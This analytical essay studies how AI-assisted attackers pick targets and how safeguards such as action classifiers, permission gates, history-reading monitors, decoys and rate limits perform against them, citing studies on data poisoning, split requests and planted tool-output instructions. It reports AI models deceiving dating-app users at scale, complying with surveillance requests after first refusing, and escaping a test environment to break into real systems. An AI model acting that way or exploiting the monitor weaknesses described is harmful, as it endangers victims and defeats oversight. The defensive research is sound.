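Ranking hosts by the published severity of their flaws did worse than chance. Among the hosts left after an initial screening, the five with the highest severity included 3.00 real ones on average, while five picked at random would include 3.75. The difference comes from a single small pool and could be luck. Still, a severity score describes a flaw in general and not the particular machine that has it, so it is a poor substitute for knowledge of the network.

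### What an average over random targets hides

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker adds altered examples to a model's training data so that the model gets one particular item wrong. The model works normally on everything else, so the attack barely shows in its overall accuracy, just as four forged records barely show in the archive's daily total. Researchers usually measure such attacks by their average success on random targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026) that this average is misleading.

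Researchers took 100 pictures of aeroplanes and tried to make a model mistake each one for each of nine other things, with eight trials of every combination. The average success rate was 78.94%, which describes neither the 58.67% of combinations that succeeded every time nor the 17.44% that succeeded less than 40% of the time.

Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets, which shows how strong the attack method is. They advise defenders to find and protect the most exposed examples first. For selective harm, the relevant figure depends on how much freedom the attacker has. The average success rate understates the danger if the attacker would accept any of the easy combinations, because those succeed every time, and overstates it if the attacker needs one particular target and that target is hard.

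Defenders can estimate which examples are vulnerable without running any attacks. Xu and colleagues trained clean models repeatedly and recorded how consistently the models classified each picture during training. Among the aeroplane pictures, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified and 93.83% of the time on the 50 least consistently classified.

Those are the two extremes of the ranking. In a random sample of 200 aeroplanes, the correlation between consistency and the main attack's success was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for another attack. The ranking failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, where in one comparison attacks succeeded on 66% of the pictures that were supposedly hardest to attack and 25% of those that were supposedly easiest. The researchers attribute this to too little training data for each class. A defender should check the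 ranking against some real attacks before using it to decide what to protect.

The same objection applies to tests of targeting judgement. A model could choose perfectly in some graphs or archives and randomly in others, which its average score would not show, and a person who wanted to misuse the model would need only the cases where it chose well.

### Finding the decisive step

An investigator also looks for the few actions that changed an outcome, but afterwards. Several research groups have tested whether models can read the record of a failed task and name the step that caused the failure. The most common test, Who&When, uses records of AI agents working together, in which people have marked the earliest decisive mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran it on recent models. The short records average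 nine steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Exact step named, short records | Exact step named, long records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

Random guessing would be right roughly 11% of the time on a nine-step record and 3% of the time on a 29-step record. The differences between models mean little, because the percentages are consistent with there being only 28 long records, in which case the best and worst models would differ by four records.

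These models need no special method to do this well. In June 2026, the best configuration in *FALAT* (2026), which adds a structured search through the record, named the exact step in 46.0% of short records and 29.1% of long ones. Its wrong answers were often close to the right step, so they would still save an investigator much of the reading.

But a high score on such a test can be meaningless. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied records of customer-service agents for airlines and shops. On three sets of records, a rule that always picked the last step as the point of failure was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time without reading the records, and it beat every method tested. Most of these agents had failed by giving up, and the labels marked the step where they did so.

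Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs to look for a turning point, the first action after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one. The share ranged from 2% in the shop tasks to 36% in the airline tasks, and it was 87% in a separate set of telephone-support tasks. On failures with a confirmed turning point, the last-step rule fell to about chance.

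They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the content. Always naming the first step is right 16% of the time on the short Who&When records, and always naming the last step is right 12% of the time on the long ones. The recent models in Zheng and colleagues' test do much better than these rules, so they show skill at finding decisive steps.

Some of the remaining errors come from disagreement about what "decisive" means. When Naagarajan and Streif told the model Mistral-Small-24B that the point of giving up counted as decisive, its accuracy on one set of airline records rose from 41% to 85%. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues more broadly that one failed run can have several valid causes, so a test with a single right answer will mark some good answers wrong. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids much of this uncertainty by replaying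 successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and then introducing an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. These introduced errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Zheng and colleagues also fitted probes to the internal activity of seven small open models. On short records, Qwen2.5-7B identified the faulty step at most 14% of the time, while a probe found it 48% of the time. The probes were trained on records with the mistakes marked, so they may have partly learned where mistakes tend to occur. But the researchers also raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to 30% by strengthening the link between the parts that attended to the faulty step and the parts that wrote the answer.

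Finding the cause of a failed run is easier in one respect than choosing a target beforehand, because the reader already knows that the run failed, whereas a forger has to predict which change will matter.

### Choosing separately from doing

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 score a model's choice of target separately from its success in acting on that target. The defence and decisive-step tests involve no action, and the decoy study's main score combines choosing a target with breaking into it. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two, using harmless tasks and some of the leading models of late 2026. The models controlled a robot in simulated kitchens, where they had to find hidden objects, inspect things or work out how a mechanism opened.

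The researchers tested the physical skills separately by telling the model what it would otherwise have had to discover.

| Model | Separate skills | Full tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 14% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 12% |

The gap between the columns doesn't prove that the models decided badly. A full task combines many skills, and a robot that succeeds at each skill 80% of the time would complete five in a row only a third of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore used fixed rules to trace each failure to its first uncorrected error. Missing evidence and wrong decisions accounted for 64% to 72% of failures, and poor execution for 19% to 23%. Most of the rest were accidents, such as knocking over something the task needed.

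In about a quarter of failures, a necessary object stayed in a drawer, box or other hiding place that the model never opened. The model had usually seen the hiding place five times or more. Slow handling may explain some of these cases, because the models often ran short of their 200 moves. GPT-6.1 Sol frequently used all of them before finishing, and Opus 5.5 typically had only about 24 left when it gave up.

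These tasks cover only part of targeting judgement. They test where the robot chooses to look, but the instructions already give it the goal. They do show why separate scores are useful, since Opus 5.5 was slightly better than GPT-6 Astra at the physical skills, but Astra completed 1.7 times as many full tasks.

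## Safeguards that judge what each action does

The archive's staff can also grade every record as routine, important or critical, so that an alarm can respond to which records somebody edits as well as how much they edit. The staff must assign the grades before the intruder arrives. Every consequence-based safeguard needs advance knowledge of this kind, such as a list of valuable records, a written rule or an idea of what users have authorised.

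### Counting by tier

A monitor could use the grades by giving routine edits a weight of 1, important ones 100 and critical ones 10,000, and sounding an alarm when the day's total is too high. The total averages about 29,900, with a standard deviation of about 10,050. Nearly all the variation comes from critical edits, which average one a day but number zero on some days and two or three on others. One extra critical edit therefore raises the total by only about one standard deviation. Four extra ones are noticeable, but a plain count of critical edits would reveal them just as well. The weighted total also hides almost everything else. For example, the careless intruder's 400 edits typically add about 800 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

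Counting each tier separately works better. The table gives the chance that each alarm sounds on a given day.

| Alarm sounds when | Harmless day | 400 careless edits | 40 extra important edits | 4 extra critical edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all edits reach 10,300 | 0.13% | 84% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| the weighted total reaches 65,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 63% |
| important edits reach 130 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 85% | 0.2% |
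| critical edits reach 5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 63% |

The alarm set at five critical edits a day misses the four forgeries only when the staff make no critical edits that day. Lowering the threshold to four would catch the forgeries every time, but would raise false alarms from about one a year to about seven.

A single forged title would still usually pass, because it brings the day's count to five only 1.9% of the time. But the archive gets one critical edit on an ordinary day, so instead of relying on a count, it can have somebody check each one before it takes effect.

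These safeguards fail if the grades are wrong, and even organisations with plenty of data make grading mistakes. Meta uses a machine-learned score to predict which changes to its software will cause an incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, while the other 40% are treated as safe.

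### Asking before irreversible steps

An approval rule has to identify which actions nobody can undo. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding what to automate, because it "converts an error into a cost".

Reversibility is harder to establish than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts an action as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the actor can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A forged land title may meet all three conditions at first, but once a bank has lent money against it, restoring the old record won't recover the loan. Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In the paper's file experiments, putting back a saved copy erased changes that someone else had made since.

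Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools for AI agents on a five-level scale from harmless to irreversible. One of the researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions. Of the 148 ratings from this review, 75 matched the original grade and 67 were higher. The differences show how much a grade depends on judgement, for instance about whether an outsider might see the change, but they don't measure accuracy.

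They then replayed recorded runs of an AI agent to see where their gate would have required approval. It would have done so before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to one action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. All 11 extra cases came from treating web page fetches as possible leaks. The gate would also have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of about 22%, which would interrupt a person often.

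### Monitors and classifiers

A monitor that reads an actor's history can detect harm that no single action reveals. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tested such monitors on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users, AI agents and tools. In some, the user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and in others, a tool's output contained planted instructions. Each monitor scored the messages for suspicion, and the researchers set its threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

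When Gemma 4 was the monitor and read one message at a time, it caught 78% of the split requests. When it read the whole history and judged the agent's latest action, it caught 94% of the split requests and 99.7% of the planted instructions. A monitor that read the same history but judged the intent of the requests caught 96% of the split requests, but no threshold brought its false-positive rate on planted instructions below 63%. A monitor therefore has to be designed for the kind of harm it is meant to catch, and one designed for a single threat can fail completely on another.

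Even the good monitors often flagged at the wrong time. On split requests, the action monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm in only 43% of cases. Most of the other first flags came earlier, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The 43% figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same conversations they scored.

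Classifiers that approve or block each action must decide quickly and make few mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that supervises the company's coding agent. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and compares each action with more than twenty rules, such as a ban on destroying data irreversibly. It has to be told in advance which systems the user trusts. A fast filter flags doubtful actions, and a slower stage then reasons about them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action.

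*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) tested that reviewer on synthetic cases of agents overstepping their task. The reviewer checks only actions that would reach outside a restricted workspace, which make up 720 of 10,000 actions in an illustrative example.

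All of these classifiers judge an action from its text, which may not reveal what the action does. A command to clear out old files might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script it calls. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, therefore ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and showed a model what had changed. They tested this on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe twin with the same request and command. When the model wasn't shown what had changed, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

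Written rules also need detail. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) checked synthetic actions against 23 rules. Beno works for a company that makes such a gate. The table shows the results for Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, first with one-sentence rules and then with examples of what each rule did and didn't cover.

| Safeguard | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
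|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues: one message at a time, split requests | 78% | up to 10% of conversations |
| Pramod and colleagues: whole history, split requests | 94% | up to 10% of conversations |
| Anthropic: fast filter only | 93% | 8.5% of actions |
| Anthropic: both stages | 83% | 0.4% of actions |
| Ji and colleagues: same system, ambiguous tasks | 30% | 32% of actions |
| Trębacz and colleagues | 90% | about 0.9% of reviewed actions |
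| Wu and colleagues: with observed effects | 84% | 1% of safe twins |
| Beno: one-sentence rules | 89% | 31% of actions |
| Beno: rules with examples | 98% | 4.8% of actions |

These rows aren't directly comparable because the cases differ so much. Anthropic's 83% comes from only 52 real incidents, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the same two stages caught 94%. Ji and colleagues' result covers only the actions that the classifier checked. The system missed 81% when the actions it let through unchecked are also counted. The 0.9% for OpenAI's reviewer is the share of actions it refused although users had approved them. Users sometimes approve harmful actions, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

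Beno's results also show how small error rates add up. With one-sentence rules, each rule flagged only about 2.5% of the cases that did not violate it, but each action was checked against 23 rules, and nearly a third of harmless actions triggered at least one.

Published rates can also depend on what counts as a flag. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector that can allow a case, deny it or refer it to a person. In a single run, its false-positive rate was 11.70% and its catch rate 94.77% if referrals counted as flags, and 1.51% and 0.80% if they did not. The detector referred 68.5% of all traffic, which neither pair of figures shows. An evaluator should ask for the referral rate before comparing detectors.

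### Decoys

A decoy is a fake record, password or machine that no honest user has a reason to touch, so its false-positive rate can be close to zero. If an intruder can't tell real items from fakes, the chance that one pick raises an alarm is, as *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives it,

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where m is the number of real items, k the number of decoys and β the share of touched decoys that the detector misses.

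Suppose the archive holds 300 land titles, adds 100 convincing fakes and raises an alarm whenever a fake is edited. Forging one title would then have a 25% chance of setting off the alarm, and forging four would have about a 68% chance. The careless intruder's 400 edits, spread over all 300,000 records, would have only about a 12% chance. Decoys among the most valuable records therefore work best against selective harm, which safeguards that count actions are worst at catching.

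The formula assumes that the forger picks at random among the valuable records. The clerk with thirty years in the building would know which titles were fake, and a forger who wanted one particular neighbour's house would never touch a fake. Convincing fakes also require inside knowledge, because real credentials reflect the habits of the organisation that issued them, as *PHANTOM* (2026) points out. A software agent that indexes the whole archive will open every decoy in the course of legitimate work, so the alarm should respond to edits, not to reads.

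Decoys have been good at detecting skilled human attackers. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reports an experiment in which more than 130 security professionals attacked a test network of 50 real machines. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys. Everyone who faced decoys set off an alert before breaking into a real machine. The participants had little time and faced no live defenders, which may have made them less careful. In an earlier trial, a three-person team that had studied the decoy system in detail avoided alerts but had to work more slowly.

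Keeping decoys secret may matter less than defenders think. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise their decoys. But in Ferguson-Walter's experiment, participants who had heard there might be deception attacked twice as many decoys as those who hadn't.

### Objections

Nobody may know that a record matters until the harm is done. A birth certificate can sit in the routine tier for decades and then decide an inheritance. An intruder who can't foresee the inheritance case can't deliberately target the certificate either. The danger is greatest when the intruder can predict which records will matter better than the staff can, because of inside information or a better model. Some precautions need less foresight. For example, if the archive keeps the old version of every record and delays edits by a day, it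 can reverse a bad edit to a record of any grade, provided somebody notices in time.

Another objection is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives strong evidence of this. Users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, though the company was testing its own product and gives no false-positive rate for that comparison.

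The usual reply is to ask for approval less often. That would help, because the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. But 17% is still poor, so asking less often won't be enough to make an archivist careful. The form of the question probably matters too. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented, perhaps because it is easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a command. The archive could show the old and new owners of a land title side by side and ask for the deed of sale. If its reviewers were no better than the testers and their errors were independent, they would have a 44% chance of stopping at least one of four forged titles.

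Monitors that read histories reduce users' privacy. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and their results show that some of the conversations monitors flag lead to no harm. When the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have taken its first harmful step, most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations.

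Safeguards that read less sometimes protect better. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on real cases of overstepping when it also read the agent's explanations and tool outputs. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a model that saw only the command and its effects allowed harm in 1.0% of dangerous tasks and blocked no safe twins. It did worse when it read the whole dialogue. For split requests, however, the monitor that read everything caught more than the one that read one message at a time, so limiting what a monitor reads to protect privacy measurably reduces detection. A reasonable compromise is to read histories only for accounts that can reach critical records.

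Finally, a list of critical records would show a forger who stole it which records to target. The staff can reduce this risk by grading whole categories, such as land titles, whose importance is no secret, and by letting the software look up only the grade of the record somebody is trying to edit. Beno's results suggest that general descriptions can be enough. When he replaced the names of particular commands and tools in the examples with descriptions of what they did, the ten strongest models' catch rates changed by at most half a percentage point. He didn't test lists of valuable assets, though, and some assets, such as the homes of protected witnesses, have no harmless general description.

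### Counting and judging together

Let h₁ be the harm that the worst possible action would do, h₂ the harm of the next worst, and so on. If the harms simply add up, a cap of k actions limits total harm to

h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ

and no further. The more familiar estimate, k times the average harm, holds only for someone who chooses blindly.

In the archive, 299 extra edits on an average day don't set off the original alarm. If the weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 measure harm, 299 careless edits cause about 900 points of harm on average, while an intruder who forged 299 critical records would cause 2.99 million. If the archive adds the alarms at 130 important and five critical edits, and staff stop all editing when any alarm sounds, the intruder can make at most three critical, 29 important and 267 routine edits without setting one off. Those edits would cause about 33,000 points of harm, 90 times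 less than before, and the three alarms together would sound falsely only two or three times a year. If a reviewer also stopped every forged critical edit, about 3,200 points would remain.

Judging each action is therefore most useful when actions are few and each could do great harm. For less harmful actions, counting limits how many get past the judge. Counting also catches the agent that rewrites dates throughout the archive, even though each edit would pass inspection on its own.

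Some existing systems both judge each action and count actions. Meta automatically approves some changes written by AI, but only if they score as low-risk, and it limits each source to between 10 and 2,000 such changes a day, depending on its record. Adams and colleagues report that automatically reviewed changes cause incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Because the system selects safe changes for automatic review, the lower rate is better evidence for the selection than for the review. For shared files, ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* reports a practitioner's advice to set alerts for bulk downloads and place one or two decoys in the same folders.

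A safeguard can also count its own refusals. Anthropic's coding agent must stop and hand over to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent that could keep trying would eventually succeed. Stopping it after three refusals would limit its chance of success to about 43%. Real errors are probably not independent, because a classifier that misjudges a situation once may well misjudge it again.

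The combination still depends on accurate grades. If the archive's staff had mistakenly graded ten critical records as routine, an intruder who knew which ones could forge all ten without setting off any of the three alarms. Those ten edits would do 100,000 points of harm, three times as much as everything else the alarms let through.

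## What reports of real misuse show about volume and targeting

The archive's intruders are invented. Evidence about real attackers who use AI comes mainly from the companies whose models they used and the security firms that investigate break-ins. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts found that the variety of an attacker's techniques is only a weak sign of risk.

### Risk and variety in 832 banned accounts

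Anthropic banned these accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. From the accounts banned in that time, Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to match to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, so attackers who asked for very little were less likely to be included. The researchers summarised each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

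They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the harm that followed or could have followed. Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, so the whole risk is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they wanted a score above zero for somebody who had built working malware but had no known victim, or for a beginner who had stumbled on a dangerous tool without meaning harm. The score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

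The number of techniques an account used correlated weakly with its score (r = 0.27). If both quantities followed a bell curve, an account with more techniques than the median would have an above-median score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The median account used 16 techniques. One espionage operation, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques and scored the maximum of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

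The kind of help attackers asked for was more informative. The 54 accounts that used the model to move from machine to machine inside a network they had already entered had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted risk nearly as well. This seems to support judging actions by their consequences, though part of the result may come from the scoring itself, which gives this kind of activity extra weight.

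The weak correlation has several possible explanations besides the obvious one. All the data come from Anthropic, which also designed the score, and there is no separate measure of the damage done. The study also includes only accounts that had already been caught. Ordinary customers use no attack techniques and pose hardly any risk, so counting techniques could separate attackers from everyone else quite well but still rank the attackers poorly. If Anthropic tends to notice accounts that either use an unusual variety of techniques or are unusually dangerous, accounts that are neither will be missing, which weakens the correlation among those that remain.

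The number of techniques an account used is also a poor guide to how many requests it made. The 13,873 observations come to 16.7 per account, almost the same as the median number of techniques, so the data seem to record whether an account used a technique and not how often. An account that made the same request 10,000 times would look the same in the data as one that made it four times. The operation that scored 100 broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries, using software that let the model do much of the work on its own. Counting its techniques did not flag it, but counting its requests might well have. The study is therefore good evidence against ranking attackers by the variety of their methods, but it provides hardly any evidence about rate limits.

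### Theft and fraud in bulk

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Much of the harm it describes was done in bulk. One criminal, whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations. Login tokens let whoever holds them pose as a signed-in user, and the criminal also copied more than 2,100 sets of them from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another breach, an attacker reached the data of thousands of organisations through a single provider.

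Even this theft involved some selection. A provider that holds its customers' data is like a hub in a network, and breaking into one is worth far more than breaking into a random company. But the thief did not have to know which of the 200 customers mattered, and the copying was large and fast enough to trigger an alarm on mass downloads.

A China-based app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps that advertised their users as human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible within any exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which people said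 they were seriously ill.

A safeguard that judged each message separately would have found little wrong with most of these messages. The scale of the operation was much harder to explain as innocent, so this is a real case where counting works better than judging.

Counting works only if it covers everything one actor does. Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI company Moonshot of secretly passing almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days, and of keeping at least some of the answers to train its own models. Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account a day. No reasonable limit on a single account would catch that. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time, so the harder part of counting is working out which accounts belong together.

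High volume also doesn't guarantee much harm. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and hardly any real readers responded. The influence operations that reached the most people already had a broadcaster, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic whose daily programmes carried Russian talking points. Audiences are concentrated in a few outlets, so an operation with access to one of them could reach many people without dozens of fake sites.

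### Choosing a few people

Other cases in the September report are as narrow as the archive's four forged records. A police academy student in China had Claude write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements. Claude refused at first but complied when the student asked again. An Iranian surveillance unit's analysis of 155,216 social media posts named 39 opposition accounts. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also had a model impersonate an activist in live conversations with his contacts.

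| Operation | Volume | Singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | 2.4 million messages in two weeks | nobody in particular |
| Breach of a software provider | data of about 200 organisations | one provider |
| Iranian surveillance unit | 155,216 posts | 39 accounts |
| Exiled opposition group | about 52,000 messages | dozens of people |
| Police academy student | one successful request | ten people |

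In the Iranian cases, the surveillance unit went through about 4,000 posts for every account it named. An AI provider that counts how much material a customer feeds into a model, or a social network that counts how many profiles a visitor copies, could notice this reading stage, even though the harm that follows may be a single arrest. The US rule on bulk personal data relies on the same reasoning.

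The police academy student's case is different because there was almost nothing to count. One successful request produced guidance on ten people. Software could judge this request only by its content, and the model judged it correctly the first time but wrongly the second.

Sometimes the people who gather the data are not the ones who choose the victims. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards, nearly all belonging to people of no interest to the security service. An officer can request a dossier on any phone number, and the platform doesn't require a court order. In Europe, a lone activist combined tens of millions of stolen and leaked records into a search engine that let anyone look up a political movement's supporters by name. In both cases the bulk collection happens once, and each later use can be a search for one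 person.

Selective harm can also be done in bulk. According to Anthropic, a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that used to need many teams of analysts is now one office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens, and each file recorded anything that might serve as leverage against a particular person. Hardly anyone could do such targeted work at this scale when each file took an analyst several days.

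### Who picked the target

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortion case from the summer of 2025 in which one person used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude made choices that a criminal would once have made. The operation scanned thousands of internet connections and broke in where it could, rather than picking victims for their wealth.

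The model began to select once it was inside a victim's systems, where it chose which data to take and analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. The model also drew up a plan for making money from each victim, with alternatives such as selling the data or threatening individuals whose details were in it.

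Setting a ransom requires an estimate of what avoiding a loss is worth to the victim. In the experiments on the value of information, researchers supplied the stakes, but here the model had to find them in budgets and payrolls. The case is therefore a useful addition to the experiments, though it is weak evidence. Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid, so it is unclear whether the model's ransom amounts were reasonable. The criminal had also given the model instructions that included a scheme for prioritising targets, which makes it hard to separate the model's judgement from the criminal's.

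A year later, people still chose the victims in the cyber cases. Anthropic writes that humans "have retained the decisions that matter most to them", including selecting targets and reviewing what the software brought back. The clearest example is an espionage group that the company links to the Russian state. The group used AI at every stage, but a person made each targeting decision, and it concentrated on Ukrainian officials and on companies that make parts for military drones. Humans directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in the report.

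The model made more of the targeting decisions once the criminals had broken in. Many of them didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the model to work out where the valuable information was. In the archive example, the human chose the archive and the model looked for the land titles. The model's choice matters more to a defender because it determines how few records an intruder has to touch.

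In the surveillance cases, models also helped to choose people. Chinese operators had Claude score posts and articles by political sensitivity and flag possible targets. Another operator had it rate Uyghurs and others in Syria by how open they might be to recruitment, given their debts or their separation from relatives. The operators chose the group and the criteria beforehand, and the model sorted people by those criteria. In 2025, a criminal on a Russian-language forum similarly used Claude to profile victims of password-stealing software from their browsing records.

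Cases in which an AI system picks a target without any human are rare in these sources. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini and colleagues, 2026) discusses one that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, both disclosed. Models in an authorised test, with their safeguards deliberately relaxed, escaped from the test environment and broke into real production systems to reach their objective. This was a testing accident rather than misuse, and no attacker had directed the models to those systems. It shows that models can choose targets themselves, even though present attackers usually make that choice.

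Analysts may also be slow to notice if that habit changes. As Guru and colleagues point out, ATT&CK has no entry for an AI system that selects its own targets. Anyone who records attacks only in the catalogue's terms will therefore leave out that the AI chose the target.

### How the two predictions fare

Given the economics of targeting, AI should bring more bulk harm if it mainly makes attacks cheaper, and more selective harm if it mainly makes research on targets cheaper. Official statements about cyberattacks mostly describe cheaper attacks. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as writing that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the agency titled its advice to defenders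 *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and attackers ran them with freely available tools and cheap open models.

The NCSC takes the same view in its annual review. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but thinks AI is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports similar findings from research released around a large security conference that August. Anthropic's explanation is economic. AI lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the possible gain about the same, which makes "previously marginal targets viable" and encourages attackers to go after more of them with less attention to each.

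Attackers who use familiar weaknesses may still be selective. After getting in, an intruder may take everything or look for four particular files. The NCSC's remark about novelty concerns methods, so it is compatible with either prediction.

The dating apps are more specific evidence for cheaper attacks. At least 25,000 people received personal attention through them. Most were presumably not rich, and they didn't need to be, because the studio charged small amounts for messages.

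The evidence that AI makes it easier to research targets comes mostly from governments. An office that produces thousands of personal files a month, or a unit that reduces 155,216 posts to 39 accounts, is using AI mainly to find out who matters. The evidence from the banned accounts is weaker. Between the first and second halves of the study year, searches for user accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the building of attack tools by 12%. That would fit a shift from producing attack material to exploring networks. But automated data theft also rose by 6.2%, which would fit the opposite prediction just as well. *AI Cyberattacks* (Underhill, 2026) lists identifying high-value targets among attackers' current uses of AI, along with faster break-ins and password theft.

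Both predictions hold, but for different attackers. Thieves and fraudsters need many paying victims and gain most when each attempt takes little effort. A security service already knows what kind of person it is looking for and doesn't need to get money out of them, so it gains most when reading takes little effort. This division is rough, since the Russian-linked espionage group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from an agency in North Africa, and extortionists look for the most damaging files. It is also based on cases that a company chose to publish.

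Reports nearly always omit the number of attempts per victim, which would settle the matter. The European activist got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. A criminal who wanted access to an unreleased Claude model attacked about 30 AI companies in four days but did not get access to the model. In the 2025 extortion case, thousands of scanned connections led to 17 victims. These ratios measure different things, and there are no comparable figures from before attackers had AI.

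Evidence from attackers' own computers could help fill the gap. Biasini's team at Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected logs of what attackers had typed into AI tools and sorted the activity into writing malicious software, scaling up criminal campaigns, and searching for software flaws. Choosing victims is not a separate category, which suggests that it was less common or less conspicuous than the other three, though a criminal who scales up a campaign has to pick targets somehow.

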